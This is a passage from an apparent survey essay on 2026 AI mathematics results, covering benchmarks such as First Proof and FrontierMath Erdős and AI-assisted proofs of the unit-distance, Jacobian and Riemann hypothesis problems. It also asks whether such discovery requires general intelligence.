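| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 left blank |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, according to First Proof (2026). That is about $210 and $5 per correct solution. ProofCouncil produced two more correct solutions than GPT-6 Astra did when asked once, at an extra cost of over $900 each. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but scored lower than the model alone, so a harness doesn't always help.

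According to First Proof, ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each gained two problems between June and October, which puts their June scores at seven and five. The ProofCouncil team reports a June score of six, which would make its gain three. Either way, the two rounds used different problems, and ten is a small sample. A system that could solve half of all such problems would solve seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time.

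The referees were less impressed with the writing. They found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative average scores for exposition.

First Proof thus shows that public AI systems can prove many research-level statements without mathematical help during the run. It provides much less evidence about what kind of system is needed. Every entrant relied on general-purpose models, so there was no comparison with a specialised system, which is needed to test the necessity claim.

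### FrontierMath Erdős

Participants in First Proof know that each problem has a fairly short solution, but those who attempt FrontierMath Erdős have no such assurance. Thomas Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that his website listed as open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and required that each solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The earlier Gemini study of 700 problems, by contrast, included many obscure questions that few people had tried.

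Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The benchmark leaves these out because they were no longer open. It therefore measures progress on the problems still open after AI developers and hobbyists had worked on the list, which probably lowers the scores a little.

To solve a problem, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. This avoids the need to assemble thirty referees for every new model, but it requires a checker that a system can't trick. Epoch AI uses Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator receives a trusted copy of the statement and the system's submission, and accepts the submission only if:

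- it proves exactly the trusted statement
- every definition that the statement relies on is unchanged, so that the system can't redefine a term to make the problem trivial
- it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out `sorry`, the placeholder that Lean programmers use for a missing proof
- the whole proof passes when Comparator runs it through the kernel again from the beginning

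People still have to confirm that the trusted statements match what Erdős meant. Fifty of the statements came from an existing public collection. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It could use a Lean installation, mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet. In the results of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

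Because GPT-6 Astra was not yet on sale, the harness calculated its costs using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Each failed attempt therefore cost around $550. To correct for this, the researchers counted only solutions that cost less than $300 at the real prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of Problem 1.

The benchmark run's 68 attempts cost $300 each, about $20,000 in total, or $10,000 for each of the two solutions. Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets, and resolved three more conjectures. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures resolved.

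Fourteen attempts succeeded, including repeat solutions of some conjectures, and together they cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. The cheapest disproof of Problem 74 cost $47. Publishing only that proof and its price would be truthful, but it would mislead readers about the cost of solving problems like these because it would leave out the failed attempts.

### Two of the solutions

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which is just as large but has a smaller largest member. The question is how small the largest member, *N*, can be in a set with *n* members. Powers of 2 give $N = 2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that other sets could improve on this by at most a constant factor, so that for some fixed $c > 0$

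$$N \geq c \cdot 2^n$$

for every such set. He dated the problem to 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious one.

*N* can't be much smaller, because the set has $2^n$ subsets, whose sums all lie between 0 and $nN$. For these sums to be all different, *N* must be at least about $2^n/n$. Erdős and Leo Moser later improved this bound to a constant times $2^n/\sqrt{n}$. The best construction before 2026 had $N \approx 0.22 \cdot 2^n$.

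GPT-6 Astra proved that the conjecture is false. However small a positive number $\epsilon$ we choose, some set has $N \leq \epsilon \cdot 2^n$. To see how linear algebra can help, suppose that two subsets of $\{a_1, \ldots, a_n\}$ have the same sum. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

$$x_1a_1 + x_2a_2 + \cdots + x_na_n = 0$$

where every $x_i$ is −1, 0 or 1, and they aren't all 0. We therefore want numbers $a_i$ that are as small as possible but for which this equation has no such solution. GPT-6 Astra constructed a sequence of larger and larger matrices whose determinants approach 0, and built the sets from those. (A determinant measures how much a matrix expands or shrinks volume.) Bloom found the argument more natural when he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. The proof doesn't say how large *n* has to be for a given $\epsilon$, but he thinks a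 little more work would probably supply this.

The proof of Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is easier to describe. A *graph* is a collection of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. A *tree* is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* vertices and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contains every tree with *k* vertices, where *k* is at most *n*. For *k* = 3 the only tree is a pair of edges that meet, and the claim is obvious: if no edges meet, each uses up two vertices, so there are at most *n*/2 of them. The general argument goes as follows:

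1. Put the vertices in some order and count the edges that touch the first one. Do this for all $n!$ orders and add up the results. If the graph has *m* edges, the total is $2m(n-1)!$.
2. Suppose that the graph doesn't contain a certain tree with *k* vertices. An argument by induction shows that the total is then at most $(k-2)\,n!$.
3. Therefore $2m(n-1)! \leq (k-2)\,n!$, which simplifies to $m \leq (k-2)n/2$. So a graph with more edges than this must contain the tree.

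Bloom calls this proof surprisingly short and elegant. It doesn't resemble the long casework that AlphaProof used on the hardest olympiad problem of 2024.

All five solutions are autonomous results, and the first two are unusually well documented. Since GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, the solutions can count as evidence only against the strong form of the necessity claim. The benchmark doesn't measure how good the model is at other intellectual work.

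The failures are harder to interpret than the successes because a model may find a correct argument but use up its budget while writing it in Lean, especially if the argument uses theorems that Mathlib lacks. The unit-distance proof was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI notes that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A score of 3% therefore measures how often a model both proves and formalises a result within a small budget, and the rate for proving alone may be considerably higher.

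### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. The papers form 372 groups of related results, and this figure is closer to the number of problems. OpenAI said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed complete solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The claimed complete solutions amount to about 6% of the problems given to the model.

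A rate of 6% on open problems would be remarkable, but that figure depends on the proofs being right. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Xena found a mismatch between code and paper in about 13% of theorems. If that applies throughout, Lean had confirmed the main theorem of perhaps 36% of the results.

Within days OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for new mathematics. But more errors may remain. Liu reports that OSVerify, an error-finding harness from his own collaborators, found mistakes in all eleven preprints listed in its test. The final number of withdrawals is still unclear, since specialists can't read hundreds of difficult papers in a few days.

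OpenAI also said that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000 per result. Including unsuccessful attempts, the total comes to about 32 hours for each of the 372, if those attempts used as much computing. OpenAI says that its most prominent number-theory result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from the standard procedure, so the average probably doesn't apply to it.

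OpenAI says that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). If so, human help was minimal. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment because the model is unreleased. The results show that one developer's model can produce a lot of new mathematics. They are much weaker evidence of how the model compares with others, or how much each result depends on earlier work.

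### Choosing the question

In all of these trials, somebody had already decided what to prove. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding new conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do this usefully.

*FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as writing that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Many First Proof problems are lemmas from longer papers. If Litt is right, the contributors may have done the harder part, finding the statements, before the test began.

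Sucharit Sarkar's problem in the June round, for example, defines a new kind of geometric object, built from ways of pairing up the letters of a word. The problem is to determine whether the object can always be shrunk to a point. Sarkar wrote that the novelty lay in the definition. Once he and his co-authors understood the object, they spent a few hours trying to prove that it could always be shrunk, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. ProofCouncil also solved the problem, but the contributors had already supplied the new idea by defining the object.

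FrontierMath Erdős requires more in this respect. Nobody told GPT-6 Astra to count edges over all orderings of the vertices, or which inequality to prove about the total, so it had to find a useful intermediate statement as well as prove it. This is some evidence that AI can do part of what Litt describes. But he also describes his research as looking for the most basic situation that mathematicians don't understand, and solving problems as secondary. A benchmark made of existing conjectures can't test whether AI can find such situations.

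The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed an experiment that comes closer to testing whether AI can build theory. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, researchers would give a theorem prover the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, which concerns the size of certain whole numbers, but no outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 using a large body of geometry that others had developed over decades. Without that geometry, the system would have to invent a substitute or find a completely different route, though it would still be answering a question that Ramanujan asked in 1916.

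## Individual research results from unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

The most important AI proofs of 2026 came from outside controlled trials. Companies or their employees chose the problems, and nobody set the number of attempts in advance. These proofs can still test the claim that discovery needs general intelligence, if we can separate the system's contribution from the contributions of the people involved.

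### Unit distances

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point has four neighbours one unit away, which gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős noticed that a finer grid can give more pairs, because we can choose its spacing so that points are one unit apart in more directions.

For example, $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, so the distance $\sqrt{65}$ occurs in 16 directions on a grid of whole-number points. If we shrink the grid until $\sqrt{65}$ becomes 1, each point far from the edges has 16 neighbours at unit distance, and *n* points form about 8*n* such pairs.

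The reason 65 works so well is that both of its prime factors split in the *Gaussian integers*, the numbers $a + bi$ with *a* and *b* whole and $i^2 = -1$. There 5 is $(2+i)(2-i)$ and 13 is $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Choosing one factor of each prime gives

$$(2+i)(3+2i) = 4 + 7i, \qquad (2+i)(3-2i) = 8 - i$$

which are two of the 16 directions. Every further prime that splits doubles the number of directions, so $1105 = 5 \cdot 13 \cdot 17$ has 32. But each new prime is larger than the last, and the grid has to be big enough to contain the distance. With *n* points, this method gives about

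$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant *c*. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that tends to 0.

OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements with more than $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta > 0$ and arbitrarily large *n*. Liu names the two ingredients as number fields and an argument that goes back to Golod and Shafarevich. A *number field* is a system of numbers that we get by adding roots of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions, and its *degree* measures how much larger it is than the fractions. The idea is roughly as follows:

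1. In a suitable field of degree 2*d*, one small prime splits into *d* pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives $2^d$ combinations, without any need for larger primes.
2. The points in the plane come from the field's own "whole numbers", up to a certain size. If the fields don't become too complicated as *d* grows, there are about $C^d$ of these for some constant *C*.
3. The Golod–Shafarevich argument supplies an endless sequence of fields that stay simple enough.
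4. Since $2^d$ is a fixed power of $C^d$, the number of directions is a fixed power of the number of points.

This sketch leaves out a real difficulty. Not every combination of factors corresponds to a number in the field, so the proof must also show that enough of them do.

The result impressed mathematicians, though it doesn't settle how large the maximum is, because the best upper limit is still about $n^{4/3}$. Timothy Gowers wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", according to Quanta Magazine. He added that no earlier AI proof had come close. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who later joined OpenAI, called the construction intimidating. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and streamlined it.

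According to OpenAI, people supplied only the problem, so the result was autonomous. Liu reports that days later Anthropic announced a slightly weaker disproof that its model Claude Mythos had found independently, so the success was probably not a fluke of one system.

It arguably also introduced a new method. Four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. Under the conjecture, the number of distinct sums or the number of distinct products must grow quickly as a set of numbers gets larger. Their counterexample is a set of real numbers, and the conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

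### Counterexamples that anyone can check

The unit-distance proof needed experts to check it. The next famous result, in July, needed little more than a computer algebra program.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps given by polynomials. With one variable it is easy: if the slope of a polynomial is constant and not 0, the polynomial is $ax + b$, and we can undo it. With several variables, the *Jacobian determinant* replaces the slope. It measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The map

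$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y)$$

has determinant 1 everywhere, and we can undo it by subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first. The conjecture was that every polynomial map with a constant, non-zero determinant has an inverse of this kind.

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map of degree 7 in three variables. Its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, but it sends different points to the same place, so it can't have an inverse. Anyone can check this by computing the determinant from the nine partial derivatives and substituting the points. According to Liu, others verified it within a day in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and Terence Tao wrote an explanation. The example also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because we can add variables that the map leaves unchanged.

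Liu adds that experts mostly care about the two-variable case, which remains open. The human contribution is harder to judge. Alpöge found the map with Claude Fable 5, and the published details of the prompt mention only encouragement, which is too little information to classify the result as autonomous with much confidence.

In August Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The smallest of the twelve has 668 rows, and a program can check it in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

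Results like these require hardly any trust in the people who announce them, but the finished object contains little evidence about how a system found it. The same table of 1s and −1s could come from a deep idea or a well-organised search.

### Zeros on the critical line

Anthropic gave a much fuller account of its next result, which concerns the *Riemann zeta function*

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

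Mathematicians extend this formula to complex values of *s*. The points where the resulting function is 0 determine the finer details of how the primes are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line, where the real part of *s* is ½. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. This time it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself:

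| Role | Copies |
|---|---|
| Developed the key mathematical ideas | 2 |
| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 |
| Tried to develop new ideas and failed | 30 |
| Checked the arguments | 13 |
| Helped write the paper | 2 |

The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens. The copies ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, refereed one another's work, and downloaded 54 papers to see whether somebody had already found the result. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these messages helped the model get past its initial doubt that it could make progress.

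The proof combines a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with a recent series of papers by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. Its main step resembles a fact about ordinary numbers. If a list of numbers has a positive sum *S*, and their squares add up to *Q*, then at least $S^2/Q$ of the numbers are positive. If *S* = 6 and *Q* = 9, at least four of the numbers must be positive. Claude set up an algebraic expression in which zeros on the line contribute a positive part and zeros off the line contribute a negative part, and estimated the corresponding sums. Anthropic credits Claude with the "courage" to treat both kinds of zero together.

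Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the paper, two outside experts examined it at short notice, and another employee worked with Claude on a formal proof in Lean. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the result significant progress on a related question but no progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

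This case is particularly useful for assessing the necessity claim because Sumner couldn't have accidentally supplied a mathematical idea, as an expert might. The model also switched to a related question without being told to, after failing at the one it was given. The result is a good example of recombining published methods, though specialists had had years to combine them and hadn't.

### From a determinant to the Riemann hypothesis

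Three months later the bound was obsolete, because Alpöge and Claude had proved that all the zeros lie on the line. An equivalent statement about primes makes their approach easier to follow. Take every power of a prime up to *X*, add up the natural logarithms of the primes concerned, and call the total $\psi(X)$. Up to 10 the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so

$$\psi(10) = 3\log 2 + 2\log 3 + \log 5 + \log 7 \approx 7.83$$

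Similarly, $\psi(100) \approx 94.05$. The total is always fairly close to *X*, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error is never much larger than $\sqrt{X}$.

Mathematicians proved a counterpart of the hypothesis long ago for *function fields*, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, due to Sergei Stepanov, counts the points on a curve by finding a function that is 0 at all of them. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros. If each of its *N* zeros counts *m* times, as 0 does for $x^m$, then *N* is at most $D/m$, so a high multiplicity *m* gives a much stronger bound. But we detect multiplicity by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

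Alpöge's timeline of the work covers 41 days:

- **6 October:** OpenAI's large release of papers included an argument using a determinant. Alpöge recognised it as a form of Stepanov's method without multiplicity.
- **9 October:** He and Claude were looking at theta functions, a highly symmetric kind of function, on special elliptic curves. Differentiating them repeatedly gave values divisible by high powers of a prime.
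- **19 October:** They were trying to carry over a new, simple proof of the function-field case, which depended mainly on the sign of certain sums.
- **20 October:** They switched to working directly with sums over prime powers like the one above.
- **16 November:** They had a proof of the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.
- **20 November:** Alpöge announced the result.

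Alpöge described how the work was divided in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas from the function-field setting, and he guided the work to a situation where something similar might succeed with ordinary primes. Claude then moved well ahead of him. The new ideas led them to consider chains of *theta lifts*, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift in the chain could stand in for one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested that a sum over prime powers up to *X* needed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or a thousand lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians, and said there were tens of others like it.

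Alpöge has also said that he knew little about some of the mathematics involved. Claude put together the timeline after searching through the work, and Alpöge warned that he was paraphrasing parts he didn't yet understand. This account of who did what is therefore one participant's recollection, written within days of the event, and he works for the company that makes Claude. I see no reason to doubt the outline, though the details may change.

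*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, divides the finished argument into three steps:

1. Number theory provides an upper bound for certain sums over primes. It holds at every point of stretches from *Y* to $Y^{3/2}$, for values of *Y* as large as we like. This is the hard part, and it uses the chains of theta lifts.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would leave a trace in those sums that the bound rules out. Hence no such zero exists.
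3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure such breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%. These figures are rough, because Zador isn't a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, partly from file names, and they measure breadth only within mathematics.

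Zador also recalls that Tao thought in March that such a proof would probably need new mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had linked before. In October Tao still thought it needed something beyond current AI. So far, the proof seems to have needed connections between areas but no new kind of mathematics.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge did not release a conventional paper. Claude's written version had passed 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable. Instead he published the Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

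The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after four checks:

1. **The formal statement means what it should.** Experts had settled this earlier, when they vetted Mathlib's version.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and all obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
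4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

For the last check, volunteers used the exported proof, a plain record of its steps, so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they are reliable. Breitner started the experiments that led to con-leche only at the end of July.

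Outsiders could repeat the verification. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes a check run on the University of Waterloo's computers, in which a second kernel went through all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the main theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems rely on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

On the same day, a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis appeared, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that Brian Conrad of Stanford had been reading it for months. Within hours of its release, readers using AI models reported problems, but nobody could run a program to settle whether they were right.

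### Making the proof readable

Mathematicians and AI systems began to simplify the proof almost immediately. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. A more readable version has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that the 76,000-line version passed checks by six proof kernels.

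Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide that covers only the zeta function, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It is meant to follow the style of classical number theory but is far from complete. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright. On 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians at Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

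Nine days after the announcement, Axiom Math (2026) extended the method to the zeta functions of a large class of number fields in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*. The paper relies on three published results and includes a Lean proof that its main theorems follow from them. This is good evidence that the original proof contains a reusable method, but weaker evidence that people understand it, since the only listed author is a company that builds AI for mathematics.

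### Fluids and disputed credit

A famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations is whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can blow up when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged almost 5 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to write the Lean proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

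Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already devised the general strategy. They built solutions from infinitely many layers, each well behaved by itself, that blew up when combined. Each layer needed a smooth force, but the total force was not smooth. The AI agents overcame that last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

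There was also a dispute about more recent ideas. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, on closely related equations. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied it and said the company had not used their prompts or proofs. But OpenAI admits that rumours about the pair inspired its attempt. Even a rumour can help, because someone who believes a problem has just been solved has reason to think that working on it is likely to be worthwhile.

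A similar question arose over ten results OpenAI had announced on 1 August. According to Liu, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. A Lean certificate cannot resolve such disputes, because it contains no information about where the ideas came from.

Many mathematicians also want to know what happens without an outside force. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that the fluid can still blow up, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu described the proof later that month, nobody had independently checked it, and Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't released the numerical part. According to Torres, Tao called the written proof readable but incomplete.

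### How much people contributed

The cases differ greatly in how much mathematics people supplied.

| Result | Human contribution during the work | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | The problem | Nine mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture | Encouragement; other help unclear | Direct calculation and Isabelle |
| Zeros on the line | A harder problem, then encouragement | Four mathematicians and Lean |
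| Riemann hypothesis | The plan, and an expert's guidance over six weeks | Lean and several independent checkers |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | The choice of problem variants; influence of unpublished ideas disputed | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Two mathematicians working with AI | Lean code, not independently checked by November |

The Riemann proof is the most famous result, but it wasn't autonomous. It needed Alpöge, who had prepared for the problem since his student days and saw how an argument in another company's release might be useful. A defender of the claim that discovery needs general intelligence can therefore fairly say that Alpöge may have supplied whatever general intelligence the proof required.

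It is hard to tell how much Alpöge mattered. In August, Sumner gave a version of Claude the same problem with no mathematical guidance, and it failed. But guidance was not the only difference between the two attempts, since Alpöge had the October determinant argument to build on and may have had a better model and more computing. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist, judges him in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* to be perhaps the most adept individual at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't say how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models. To find out how much Alpöge mattered, somebody would have to give the same model the problem and the October papers with no further guidance.

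The unit-distance and zeros results are much better tests. In both, people supplied a problem but, as far as the published accounts show, no mathematical ideas. The proof for the Navier–Stokes equations with a force would also be a much better test if OpenAI's account is right, because drawing on published work doesn't disqualify a result.

### Does a proof count if nobody understands it?

Some critics deny that the Riemann proof is much of an achievement. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can understand and share. For most of history, a person who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and others could learn those ideas and build on them. Each reader could also, in principle, check the proof alone, and so had a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

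De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. The usual defence is that one could turn these proofs into complete formal proofs, so mathematicians regard formal proofs as the ideal. Now that AI can produce formal proofs in bulk, De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians may have to reconsider what they wanted from proofs.

The length of the original Riemann proof supports their case. Reading its 17 million lines at one a second would take more than six months without a break, and the reader probably still wouldn't understand the proof. Conrad went further and called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he didn't fully understand, according to a newspaper report that Persiflage quotes.

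Persiflage disagrees, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. A proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but now an author can have a proof without understanding it. Persiflage tells students that understanding is the goal, and writes "Now the work on RH can begin," regarding the code as a book that everyone can now try to read.

Knowing that the hypothesis is true is also valuable. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", all of which became unconditional at once. Nobody needs to understand the proof to use these results. If someone had instead found a zero off the critical line, we would surely have called that a discovery, even if the search had taught us nothing about why the zero was there.

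Anybody with enough computing power can run the checkers, and people with no stake in the result have done so. Believing the theorem therefore doesn't require taking Alpöge's word for it. Those who run the checkers have to trust the software and hardware they use, but they can repeat the check on others. A successful check doesn't explain why the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the lack of an explanation is a serious loss, and it is a reason to treat proving and understanding as separate stages of research.

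Their objection doesn't show that discovery needs general intelligence, however. Whether people can understand a proof depends partly on the readers and on how long and well organised the proof is. A very intelligent machine might write proofs that no human could follow, while a narrow program might find a one-page proof. If discovery required human understanding, the unit-distance proof would already qualify, and the Riemann proof would be an unfinished discovery that readers, rather than a more general machine, might be able to finish.

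### Possibility, frequency and necessity

The unit-distance case shows that a general-purpose model can find a new idea for a major problem. The zeros case shows that such a model can make a substantial advance without an expert operating it. Both count against the strong form of the claim that discovery needs general intelligence if the models lacked general competence, but neither case measured that.

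These individual results don't give a success rate. GPT-6 Astra's 3% score on FrontierMath Erdős is a more useful guide to an average attempt, though it was on different problems and with a small budget.

These cases also cannot establish that generality is necessary, because Claude and OpenAI's models are all general-purpose. To find out whether it is, we need to know what narrower systems can do on comparable problems.

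## Specialised systems and general-purpose models compared

The best evidence against the claim that discovery needs general intelligence would be new mathematics produced by systems that could do little else, and one such system dates from 1996.

### EQP and the Robbins problem

A *Boolean algebra* is a system that obeys the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three laws are enough to define one. If + stands for "or" and *n* for "not", two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

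$$n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x$$

Herbert Robbins proposed a slightly simpler equation in its place:

$$n\big(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))\big) = x$$

Every Boolean algebra satisfies this equation, which means that "(*x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*)" equals *x*. The Robbins problem is the converse question of whether every system that satisfies Robbins's three laws must be Boolean. Neither Huntington nor Robbins could solve it.

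William McCune's program EQP combined known equations to produce new ones, simplified the results and discarded any that grew too long. After about eight days, it had proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean.

Steve Winker had proved that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains elements *c* and *d* with $n(c+d) = n(c)$, and McCune gave EQP the task of showing that such elements exist. EQP's result was therefore not quite autonomous. But people had failed to derive the existence of these elements from Robbins's equation, and EQP did so without any human hint about the route. Because EQP was so narrow, its proof counts against both forms of the necessity claim.

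Such successes were rare, and the problem suited the program because it had three short axioms, used one basic kind of step and required no new definitions. This supports the claim that narrow systems can make only a few kinds of discovery, but not the stronger claim that every discovery needs general intelligence.

Later systems added learning but stayed narrow. In 2021 Adam Zsolt Wagner used reinforcement learning to find counterexamples to conjectures about graphs. His program trained a small neural network from scratch to build graphs, rewarding it for those that came closest to being counterexamples. PatternBoost, which alternates ordinary search with training a network on the best constructions so far, disproved a 30-year-old conjecture. The networks in both systems were trained only on constructions of this kind. Liu points out that the search took place in a narrow space fixed in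 advance, and that a program could score every candidate.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also looks for constructions, but uses language models to propose them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how it works:

1. The user writes a scoring program and supplies a few simple programs to start from.
2. A language model reads some of the better programs so far, with any advice from the user, and writes altered versions.
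3. The scoring program runs each new version and gives it a number.
4. The highest scorers become the starting point for the next round.

These programs usually search for the mathematical object instead of constructing it directly. Each has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can thus start a fast search through millions of candidates.

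Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. It did best when a slightly better construction earned a slightly better score, which let it improve gradually. Georgiev and colleagues concede that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods, but setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve took at most a few hours on average.

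One of AlphaEvolve's constructions inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, a co-author of the study. Gemini Deep Think proved that its construction for another problem was correct, and AlphaProof, the Lean prover from the 2024 olympiad, formalised the proof.

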